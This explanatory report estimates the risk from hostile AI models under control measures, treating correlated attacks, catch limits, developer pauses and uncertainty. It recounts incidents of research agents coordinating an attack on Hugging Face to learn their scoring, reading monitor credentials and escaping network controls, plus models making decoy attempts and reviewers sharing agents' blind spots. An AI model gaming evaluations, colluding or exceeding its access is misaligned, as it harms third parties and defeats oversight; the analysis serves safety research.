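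The agents were not independent trials, because one agent's progress affected what the others did. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% on the day that one of them reported a breakthrough. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents were also already similar before they made contact. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one research model, and they were all working on the same set of tests. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour found that 97 wanted to learn how the evaluation would score them, though Wijk and colleagues did not check those classifications in detail. Communication then made the agents' behavior more correlated, since some gave others assignments and many wanted to help their peers.

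A search of about 1,300 transcripts found no agent that alerted a human and only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, a company could expect about 12 alerts and would be almost certain to get at least one.

For a risk estimate, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700. Suppose a hostile model makes ten attacks on average, as in one version of the running example, but this average comes from a 1 in 70 chance of 700 attacks. At a company that never stops, the risk of a harm that needs one success falls from 39% to 1.4%, while the risk of a harm that needs 20 successes rises from practically zero to 1.4%. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely a whole group of connected agents is to attack, and how many would join. Neither estimate can come from an average rate per agent, or from a rate for agents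 working alone, which leaves out what happens when they find each other.

The incident can't provide those numbers for ordinary work, because OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the evaluation, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents towards cheating. The agents' behaviour also wasn't perfectly correlated. At least one recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join, and some ignored others' requests to wait. Still, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents divided up the work of an attack, which makes the conservative assumption that a model's copies can follow one strategy seem more plausible.

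The investigation also found some evidence that agents and their reviewers share blind spots. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. As a reviewer, it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and a second reviewing agent, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would have been badly wrong in this case, but one case isn't enough to estimate β, and the investigators did not compare these reviewers with a different model.

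### When similar attacks help the developer

Many similar attacks give a developer more chances to notice one. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, unusually heavy activity by OpenAI's agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. A single agent doing the same thing might have gone unnoticed. But the warning had limited value. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July after a short pause, and some agents were in contact again by the next day.

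The developer also learns more from the first catch when the attackers are alike. Suppose each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1% chance of being hostile. After catching and removing one, the developer would still expect about ten others. If the agents were copies of one hostile model, withdrawing that model would remove them all. After a catch, investigators also know what to search for. Once OpenAI knew about the main message board, a simple search found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts they received covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there.

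Reviewers can detect a group of attacks even when each one looks unremarkable on its own. In the earlier bell-curve example, a monitor that flags 0.01% of honest trajectories catches 11% of attacks. If the monitor can recognise four trajectories as related, it can average their scores. When the chance variation in the scores is independent, averaging halves it, and the monitor catches 90% of groups of four attacks while flagging 0.01% of honest groups. Averaging doesn't help if the monitor misjudges all four attacks for the same reason.

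An attack that depends on a few agents or one shared service can also collapse at once. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down, though they don't know why. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards.

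These advantages count for little if the attacks happen together and the harm is complete before the developer reacts.

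## What developers do after catching an attack

In the running example with ten expected attacks, the risk is 5.3% if the developer withdraws the model at the first catch and 39% if it changes nothing. A control evaluation can't show which figure applies, because the test ends when the attack succeeds or fails. The analyst has to forecast what the developer will do under pressure. The developer may tolerate several catches, repair its safeguards and keep the model deployed, or take months to understand what it has caught.

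### Why a catch can count as a success

In *Catching AIs red-handed*, Redwood Research argues that catching a hostile model in an attack greatly reduces its chances of succeeding later, because a developer who only suspected that the model might be hostile now has proof and an example to study. People often worry that safeguards have to work on the first critical try. The model is in a similar position, since one failed attempt may rule out all later ones. The essay concludes that researchers should mostly concentrate on the period before the first catch and ask whether a catch would come before a catastrophe, which is what the safety score S measures.

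For the argument to hold, an attack counts as caught only if the developer can show that its model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it weren't looking for chances to do so. Redwood Research expects that showing this with enough confidence would take a huge investigation, perhaps during a temporary shutdown. It also wants companies to commit in advance to stopping, because many people will oppose a shutdown. Customers, for example, may have contracts that penalise the company whenever the model is unavailable.

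According to the essay, a company that would stop using a model it knew was hostile can still reasonably deploy one that might be, if it thinks hostility is unlikely (say, 10%). It may then be worth adding safeguards that would catch a hostile model, but not everything needed to keep using that model safely afterwards.

### Why a developer might carry on

A later essay from the same group, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, doubts that companies would stop. Even a responsible developer might keep using a model it knows to be scheming if its work reduced a larger risk from other AI systems, and a less responsible one might keep using it without such a reason. "Stopping" in Redwood Research's sense also leaves a small group with access, so N falls but doesn't reach zero.

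The essay proposes a minimum policy for a company that finds strong evidence of scheming. The company should publicly disclose the evidence and halt virtually all use of models at least as capable as the one involved. It should resume use only if an independent group of experts judges that using the model is the company's best way to reduce risk. The author doesn't expect companies to act this responsibly.

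A developer that carries on also faces a higher risk, because it can no longer count on the chance that the model isn't hostile. In the running example, the overall risk was 1.1% with P(hostile) at 20%. An unmistakable catch raises P(hostile) to nearly 100%, so the risk of a catastrophe before the next catch is 5.3% if the safeguards stay the same. Better safeguards would have to cut that risk to about a fifth to bring it back to 1.1%.

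Replacing the model doesn't restore the old figure either. If a company catches its model, tries to fix the cause without a particularly principled method, and deploys a new one, Redwood Research suggests a reasonable observer might put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%. With the same safeguards, the overall risk would be 3.2%.

### A catch limit

A developer with a catch limit of K stops using the model at the K-th catch. If the model keeps attacking, the deployment avoids catastrophe only if each of the first K decisive attacks is a catch, so

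Risk with catch limit K = 1 − S^K

If the model makes only a limited number of attacks, the deployment may end before the developer reaches its limit, and the risk is lower. The table uses the running example, with S at 94.7%.

| Catch limit (K) | Risk with unlimited attacks | Risk with ten expected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% |
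| None | 100% | 39% |

With ten expected attacks, a limit of ten catches is almost the same as no limit. The developer would need an S of 99.5% to bring the ceiling back down to 5.3% with that limit. With only 0.1 expected attacks, the risk stays at about 0.5% whatever the limit.

Only catches that the developer recognises as deliberate attacks count towards K. If the developer dismisses half of all catches as malfunctions, the effective S falls to 90%, and the ceiling for a limit of five recognised catches rises from 24% to 41%.

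### Repairs after each catch

The formula assumes that the developer learns nothing from a catch. Redwood Research gives an example in which safeguards catch 99% of a model's attempts to escape and the other 1% succeed. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. If the chance of an uncaught escape halves after every catch, the chance of at least one escape is only about 2%, however many times the model tries.

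In the running example, the chance that a decisive attack succeeds starts at 5.26%. If each catch leads to repairs that halve it, the chances are 5.26%, 2.63%, 1.32% and so on, which add up to 10.5%. The exact risk is slightly lower, about 10.2%, because a catastrophe can happen only once.

Halving is a guess. If repairs instead multiply the chance of failure by r each time, the total is at most

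(1 − S) / (1 − r)

| Effect of each repair on the chance of failure | Risk with unlimited attacks | Catch limit with about the same risk and no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it (r = 0.5) | 10% | 2 |
| Cuts it by a fifth (r = 0.8) | 23% | 5 |
| Cuts it by a tenth (r = 0.9) | 41% | 10 |

A developer that never stops the deployment but cuts the chance of failure by a tenth each time it catches an attack therefore takes about the same risk as one that fixes nothing and stops when it catches the tenth attack.

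*Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* suggests that continued use probably adds one to five times the risk the developer had already run before the first catch. In the running example, that would be roughly another 5% to 26%. The lower figure corresponds to repairs that halve the chance of failure, and the higher one to repairs that reduce it by a sixth.

The same author thinks that 10 to 1,000 caught attempts would probably be enough data to remove most of the risk, for example by training the model not to attack. If S stays at 94.7%, the chance of reaching the tenth catch without a catastrophe is 58%, and the chance of reaching the hundredth is under 0.5%. Researchers may be able to generate more examples from one caught attack, but the first few repairs still have to work.

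The overall risk can fall after a developer catches an attack, even though P(hostile) rises to 100%. Redwood Research gives an example with invented numbers. A developer starts with a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would eventually escape, for an overall risk of 2.5%. It catches an attempt and finds that several safeguards would each have stopped it. That finding and the repairs lower the chance of escape to 2%, which is now also the overall risk.

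The risk falls in this case because the chance of escape falls fivefold while P(hostile) rises only fourfold. Repairs that halve the chance of failure aren't enough in the running example. With P(hostile) at 20%, the total risk before the first catch is 2.0%, and the remaining risk after it is 5.2%.

A model could also make poor attempts on purpose, so that the developer fixes the wrong things or becomes too confident. A catch limit of one makes this pointless, since any recognised attempt ends the deployment. A developer that plans to keep the model deployed after a catch can't assume that catching ten decoys has made a serious attack less likely to succeed. Redwood Research therefore recommends never completely stopping control evaluations, even after many catches.

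### Delays and partial restrictions

A developer that plans to withdraw a model after first catching an attack may take time to do so. Suppose the running example covers a year, with ten expected attacks, and the developer withdraws the model 90 days after the first catch. The model makes about 2.5 more attacks on average in those 90 days, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding uncaught. The delay raises the total risk from 5.3% to 16%.

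The number of attacks during the delay matters more than the length of the delay. If the model makes ten attacks spread over a year, a 30-minute delay adds almost no risk, but if it makes all ten within an hour, the same delay raises the risk to about 26%.

Instead of withdrawing the model, the developer might remove its access to sensitive systems. Suppose the developer removes access for 90% of the remaining attack opportunities after the first catch, and keeps the model deployed even if it catches more attacks. If the model attacks at the same rate in the other 10%, the total risk is 9.4%, compared with 5.3% if the developer withdraws the model at the first catch and 39% if it does not respond. But if the model moves its remaining attacks to the tasks where it still has access, the restriction does not reduce the risk.

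A pause by itself reduces the risk even less. If a company halts a year-long deployment for 11 days and resumes with the same safeguards, it removes 3% of the opportunities, and the risk falls from 39% to 38%. Almost all the benefit of a pause comes from what the company finds and fixes before it resumes.

### What companies did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how companies respond when their agents act outside their limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one involving a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw the model get around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole trajectory and can pause it.

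OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. The replay is evidence that repairs can work, but it probably overstates how well they work, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these same incidents in mind.

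OpenAI published that account on 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI realised on the same day that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every research run in which models used tools, so repairs in one part of a company may leave S unchanged in another.

In the July incident, OpenAI also missed the meaning of a warning when it restarted the evaluations within days of the outage its agents had caused. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company about it without knowing that its own agents were responsible.

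OpenAI realised what had happened 11 days after the attack began, and its agents remained active in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July the agents identified a weakness in a machine underlying their test environment. They had also been able to read credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. A long delay can therefore allow further attacks and also give an agent time to weaken the safeguards, which would lower S.

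OpenAI paused a substantial part of its work, but not all of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

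On 20 September, 23 days after that run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access despite the new network controls. The response was much faster this time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's monitor detected the incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

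During that pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company repaired these flaws before resuming training on 1 October. The search improved the safeguards and showed that they had been weaker than the company knew.

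Outsiders can't easily tell how much such repairs achieve. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

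Anthropic took longer to discover its own incidents. According to Casar's office, the earliest of the three cases in which its models reached real computer systems happened in April and went undetected for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company still insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

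Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations. On 31 August it confirmed that testing would resume under new rules for outside testers and that 150 product engineers would move mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

| Incident | Time from start to discovery | Action taken | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model evades restrictions | During monitored use (no dates published) | Paused internal access, retrained the model, added monitoring | Limited access restored some weeks before 20 July |
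| OpenAI's agents cause an outage, 4 July | Investigation began the next day | Short pause in evaluations | 7 July |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, from 9 July | 11 days | Halted some research runs, paused some training for two weeks | One workload at a time, with the largest training run restarting on 28 August |
| Anthropic's models reach real systems, from April | About three months | Halted external cybersecurity evaluations | Announced on 31 August |
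| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Same day | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |

In every case, the company resumed the work it had stopped, or announced that it would, within days or weeks. The formula with repairs therefore fits these responses better than the one in which the developer stops permanently after the first catch.

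OpenAI has since tried to shorten its delays. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room stops a job's output at most 35 seconds after receiving the order. If all these steps work as planned, the delay after a concern is flagged is about an hour. None of them shortens the time before a monitor detects anything, which accounted for most of the delay in the Anthropic case.

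### From these incidents to a caught schemer

None of these incidents revealed a deliberate, long-term plan by a model against its developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how an evaluation would score them. Casar's office notes that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the model recognised that its action would be a real attack outside a simulation, but convinced itself that it was in one. A company could reasonably treat such behaviour as a flaw to fix. Proof of scheming would be a stronger reason to stop, but it might come when the company depended more on the model.

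The companies also gave up less than they would in a full shutdown. They interrupted training, evaluations and some internal use, but a company that will delay a training run for two weeks may not be willing to withdraw its main product. Outside pressure may have affected the decisions too, since an attack on another company is hard to keep private. If a monitor blocks an attempted theft of weights, outsiders may never hear about it or ask what the company did in response.

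There may be many more incidents than the table contains. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If all of them counted as catches, OpenAI's K would be above 80, which is an absurd estimate of how it would treat a proven attempt to steal its weights. So an analyst must define what counts towards K before using a company's record to estimate it.

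Company policies are also weak evidence. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The commitment concerned capabilities, not caught attacks, but an estimate for a year-long deployment should still allow for a developer dropping a voluntary promise to stop before the year ends.

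### A distribution instead of a promise

Since nobody knows how a company would respond, the analyst can assign a probability to each plausible response, calculate the risk for each, and take the weighted average. For K alone and unlimited attacks, this is

Risk = P(K = 1) × (1 − S) + P(K = 2) × (1 − S²) + …

with a final term for the possibility that the developer never stops. Putting an average K into the formula instead would hide that last possibility, and no finite average exists if the developer might never stop.

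The analyst also has to decide whether each catch brings a new chance of stopping or the developer will respond the same way every time. Suppose ten attacks are expected. If the developer has a 50% chance of stopping after each catch, independently of the others, the risk is 9.9%. If there is instead a 50% chance that it always stops at the first catch and a 50% chance that it never stops, the risk is 22%. The chance of stopping at the first catch is the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer that ignores one catch will ignore them all. If the reasons for carrying on are commercial, they will probably still apply at the next catch, so the risk is likely to be closer to 22%.

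The table gives a distribution over both K and delay, for a year with ten expected attacks. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Response | Probability | Risk if the model is hostile | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within an hour of the first catch | 50% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Takes 90 days to recognise the first catch, then stops | 20% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Stops promptly, but only at the fifth catch | 20% | 23% | 4.7% |
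| Never stops | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |

The average is 14.5%. With P(hostile) at 20%, the overall risk is 2.9%, compared with 1.1% if the analyst assumes a prompt shutdown. If the developer replaced its tolerance for five catches with a binding commitment to stop at the first, the average would fall to 10.9%. Recognising every first catch within an hour, with the other responses unchanged, would lower it only to 12.3%.

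## Carrying uncertainty through to the final probability

The 14.5% average in the last section accounts for uncertainty about how the developer would respond, but it assumes that N, a, d and u are known exactly. They are uncertain too, because there are few test attacks and some inputs rest on judgement. The formula that combines them may also be wrong.

### Sampling error

Earlier sections gave 95% upper bounds for tests in which no attack succeeded uncaught. With n independent attacks, the bound is close to

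3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 attacks, the bound on u is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, as long as n is above 30. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

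The rule applies only to a count of zero. With three uncaught successes in 300 attacks, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%.

The bound is higher when attacks are related, as in the earlier example of ten variations on each idea. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same task, a common shortcut gives the effective sample size as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

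If the 300 attacks are ten runs on each of 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same task, they provide as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent attacks, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. A hostile model that makes ten attacks at a company that never stops using it has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once if u is 1%, and a 43% chance if u is 5.5%.

The shortcut is crude. The beta-binomial model used earlier for attacks that succeed or fail together gives a bound of 3.4% for the same correlation, because it also specifies how u varies from task to task. Both methods need a value for the correlation, and 300 identical outcomes contain no information about it. The red team has to estimate it from something that did vary, such as whether each attack would have worked without safeguards. If it can't, it can fall back on counting each task once, which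 gives a bound of 9.5%.

### The influence of the prior

An estimate that combines several inputs needs a probability distribution over the possible values of u, not just an upper bound. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst describes what is known about u before the test with a prior distribution, then updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution.

The beta distribution makes the update simple. If the prior has parameters v and w, and r of n independent attacks succeed uncaught, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters v + r and w + n − r. Its mean is

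(v + r) / (v + w + n)

so the prior counts as v uncaught successes in v + w earlier attacks. When r is zero, v is the only thing that keeps the estimate above zero, and the choice of v matters a great deal. The table shows the results for 300 independent attacks with no uncaught success. The last column is the average risk over the whole posterior.

| Prior | Mean of u | 95% upper bound on u | Risk from ten attacks without stopping |
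|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1, w = 1 | 0.33% | 0.99% | 3.2% |
| v = 0.5, w = 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.64% | 1.6% |
| v = 0.1, w = 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.3% |
| v = 5, w = 95 | 1.25% | 2.3% | 12% |

The first two priors are standard choices for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge, but one gives twice the risk of the other. The last prior might come from an earlier evaluation in which five of 100 attacks succeeded uncaught. An analyst who uses it must assume that the earlier safeguards were about as good as the current ones.

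Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. The usual "uninformative" priors absurdly give a 50% chance that the rate is above one half. Winkler et al. recommend a prior that reflects what people know, and advise analysts to be candid about their uncertainty instead of conservative.

One of their reasons is that a cautious input can produce an incautious result. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate gave a chance below 2% that she had it. Using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice gave 5.3%. Similarly, a developer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a monitor will underestimate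 the chance that a particular alarm is a real attack.

Multiplying upper bounds together, like multiplying other conservative factors, gives a result more conservative than any single input. If a risk is the product of three independent inputs, each following a bell curve of the same width on a logarithmic scale, the true risk exceeds the product of their three 95% upper bounds only about 0.2% of the time. Partly for this reason, Quigley, Revie and Dawson prefer a best estimate in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, and suggest 2 / (5n) after n trials without an event. After 300 attacks without an event, the estimate is 0.13% per attack, and the risk from ten attacks is 1.3%.

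### Simulating the whole calculation

Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in every input through to the result. Touzet and colleagues include it among the established methods that AI risk models could adopt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each of N, a, d, u and K a probability distribution. The one for u can be the posterior from the control evaluation. The one for a usually has to span several orders of magnitude.
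2. Specify which inputs tend to be high or low together. For example, d and u should come from the same draw, because a monitor that catches fewer attacks lets more succeed.
3. Draw one value for each input at random and put them into the risk formula that fits the drawn K.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and keep every result.
5. Report the mean, the spread, and how much of the spread comes from each input.

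This example uses invented inputs and is simple enough to calculate exactly. A simulation would converge on the same figures. The model is hostile, and the possible values of each input are equally likely, except for the developer's response: the developer has a 70% chance of stopping at the first catch (K = 1) and a 30% chance of never stopping.

| Input | Possible values | Mean risk at each value | Share of the variance that would disappear |
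|---|---|---|---|
| N | 500,000; 2 million | 8%; 14% | 3% |
| a | 1 in 10 million; 1 in 1 million; 1 in 100,000 | 1.3%; 8.7%; 24% | 24% |
| d and u | 95% and 2%; 70% and 20% | 3.2%; 19% | 18% |
| K | 1; no limit | 6.9%; 21% | 12% |

The mean risk is 11%, but the median is only 2.1%, and the middle 90% of results run from 0.1% to 33%. The last column shows how much the variance of the risk would fall, on average, if the analyst learned that input's exact value. The attack rate matters most, and a better count of opportunities would hardly help. The four shares add up to only 57% because the rest of the variance depends on combinations of inputs. For instance, the developer's response makes little difference unless the model attacks several times.

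The worst combination has many opportunities, frequent attacks, weak safeguards and a developer that never stops. It has a 2.5% chance of being the true one, and the risk of catastrophe would then be 98%, so it accounts for more than a fifth of the mean risk. A simulation with 100 draws would include it two or three times on average. With 10,000 draws, the simulated mean would be within about 0.4 percentage points of the exact mean 95% of the time.

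Correlations between the inputs can matter as much as their values. The mean risk rises from 11% to 16% if a hostile model attacks more often when the safeguards are weak, so that the highest attack rate always comes with the weaker pair of d and u and the lowest with the stronger pair. With the opposite pairing, it falls to 6%. An analyst who draws each input separately is assuming that the inputs are independent, perhaps without noticing.

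If P(hostile) is independent of the other inputs, the analyst can leave it out of the simulation and multiply by its mean at the end. With a mean of 20%, the overall risk in the example is 2.2%.

### Why a middle value gives the wrong answer

Skipping the simulation and putting a middle value for each input into the formula can give the wrong risk. Suppose a hostile model makes ten attacks at a company that never stops, and u is equally likely to be 0.5% or 50%. The risk is 4.9% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so the mean risk is 52%.

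The arithmetic mean of the two values of u is 25.25%, and putting that into the formula gives 95%. The geometric midpoint, which is the square root of their product, is 5%, and it gives 40%. Neither is right, and the errors change with the number of attacks:

| Attacks | Mean risk | Risk using the geometric midpoint (5%) | Risk using the arithmetic mean (25.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
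| 10 | 52% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 | 70% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

With one attack, the risk is u, so the arithmetic mean gives the right answer. With more attacks, the risk rises steeply as u increases, then flattens out because it can't go above 100%. For ten attacks, raising u from 25% to 50% adds only about 5 points to the risk, while lowering it from 25% to 0.5% removes about 90. The average of the risks at 0.5% and 50% is therefore well below the risk at the average u, about 25%.

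The geometric midpoint gives too little weight to the high value of u when there are few attacks. With many attacks, even a u of 5% makes success almost certain, and using the midpoint ignores the possibility that u is only 0.5%.

Using the arithmetic mean of u can also underestimate the risk. If the harm requires at least five uncaught successes in ten attacks, it is likely when u is 50% and practically impossible when u is 0.5%, so the mean risk is 31%. Putting the arithmetic mean of u, 25.25%, into the formula gives about 8%.

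When a mean of 52% comes from two such different possibilities, a small test can also change it greatly. If u is 50%, the chance that none of ten representative, independent test attacks succeeds uncaught is only about one in a thousand. A developer that ran those ten attacks and saw no uncaught success could therefore lower its estimate from 52% to 5%. The mean alone doesn't show how valuable such a test would be, which is one reason to report the spread as well.

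### Means and medians

When the mean risk is 11% and the median is 2.1%, an analyst can make a deployment look five times safer by reporting the median. The gap tends to be large when a risk is the product of several uncertain probabilities. One very low factor makes the product very low, and the other factors can't offset it because none can exceed 100%.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. If the four are independent, the median risk is 0.23%, and there is a 69% chance that the true risk is no higher than that. There is also a one in 16 chance that all four probabilities are 95%, which would make the risk 81%. The mean risk is 6.25%, and most of it comes from that one case.

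Both figures are correct. The median describes the risk the analyst would probably find after resolving all the uncertainty, while the mean is the probability of a catastrophe given what the analyst knows now. Among 1,000 deployments with this uncertainty, each resolved independently, about 62 would end in catastrophe, not the two that the median suggests. A developer comparing its risk with a threshold such as 0.1% should therefore use the mean.

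The low median also depends on the four probabilities being independent. If one underlying fact determines them all, such as whether the developer badly misunderstands its model, they will all be high or all be low, and the mean is then 41%. People who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the others for the same reason. An analyst who combines one person's low figure with another's high one loses this correlation.

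Some forecasters report a geometric mean instead. In the example with ten attacks, the geometric mean of the two risks is 22% and the geometric mean of the two probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe is 3%, but these should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds solves that problem, but it gives a risk of 88%, when only 52% of such deployments would end in catastrophe. A geometric mean of odds may be a sensible compromise between several people's forecasts of the same event, but it is the wrong way to average over the possible values of u.

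Forecasters don't always make clear which kind of average they are publishing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of an uncertain range, although the median may be closer to what people think of as a forecaster's true belief.

### Doubt about the calculation itself

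Every draw in a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same formulas. If they leave out something important, more draws won't reveal it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

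For example, suppose a developer calculates a risk of 0.1%. It thinks there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% in that case. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

The possibility of a flaw in the argument accounts for five-sixths of the total, so further work on the safeguards would achieve less than checking the argument. At these values, the developer couldn't meet a threshold of 0.1% even by reducing the calculated risk to zero. It would first have to bring the chance of a flaw below 1%.

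The correction matters much less when the calculated risk is high. With the same doubts, a calculated risk of 5.3% becomes 5.5%. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10^−40. The chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong is far larger than 10^−40.

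Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds, then

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

If the theory, model and calculation behind an estimate have illustrative chances of 98%, 95% and 99% of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of a flaw, even though each part looks reliable. In a control estimate, the theory might be that a hostile model behaves like one told to attack. One assumption in the risk model is that the developer reacts to a catch before the next attack. A typical calculation mistake would be to multiply a rate per action by a number of trajectories. Ord and colleagues mention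 a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The error rates they collected suggest that 5% is not especially pessimistic. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of about 88%. Many of these errors are harmless, so the figures can't be used as estimates of P(flawed), but a serious error in a new and complicated risk estimate would not be surprising.

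The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to judge. If the catastrophe has to be deliberate and the flaw concerns only the safeguards, the risk can't be higher than P(hostile). With P(hostile) at 20%, the total in the example is at most about 1.1%. This limit doesn't apply if the flaw is in the estimate of P(hostile).

When the calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument pushes the total up, because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. Ord and colleagues make this point while agreeing that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also note that, although no argument is free of doubt, adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. If a second argument for the same 0.1% also has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and the total falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%.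 Two arguments that rely on the same red team or the same proxy environment are not independent, and can fail together just as two monitors can.

### The objection that such probabilities are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than adding a correction, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) are too unreliable to guide public policy. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and think each fails.

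A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how societies manage it. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed in numbers.

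The guesses also differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. The experts' 75th percentile estimate was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th percentile estimate.

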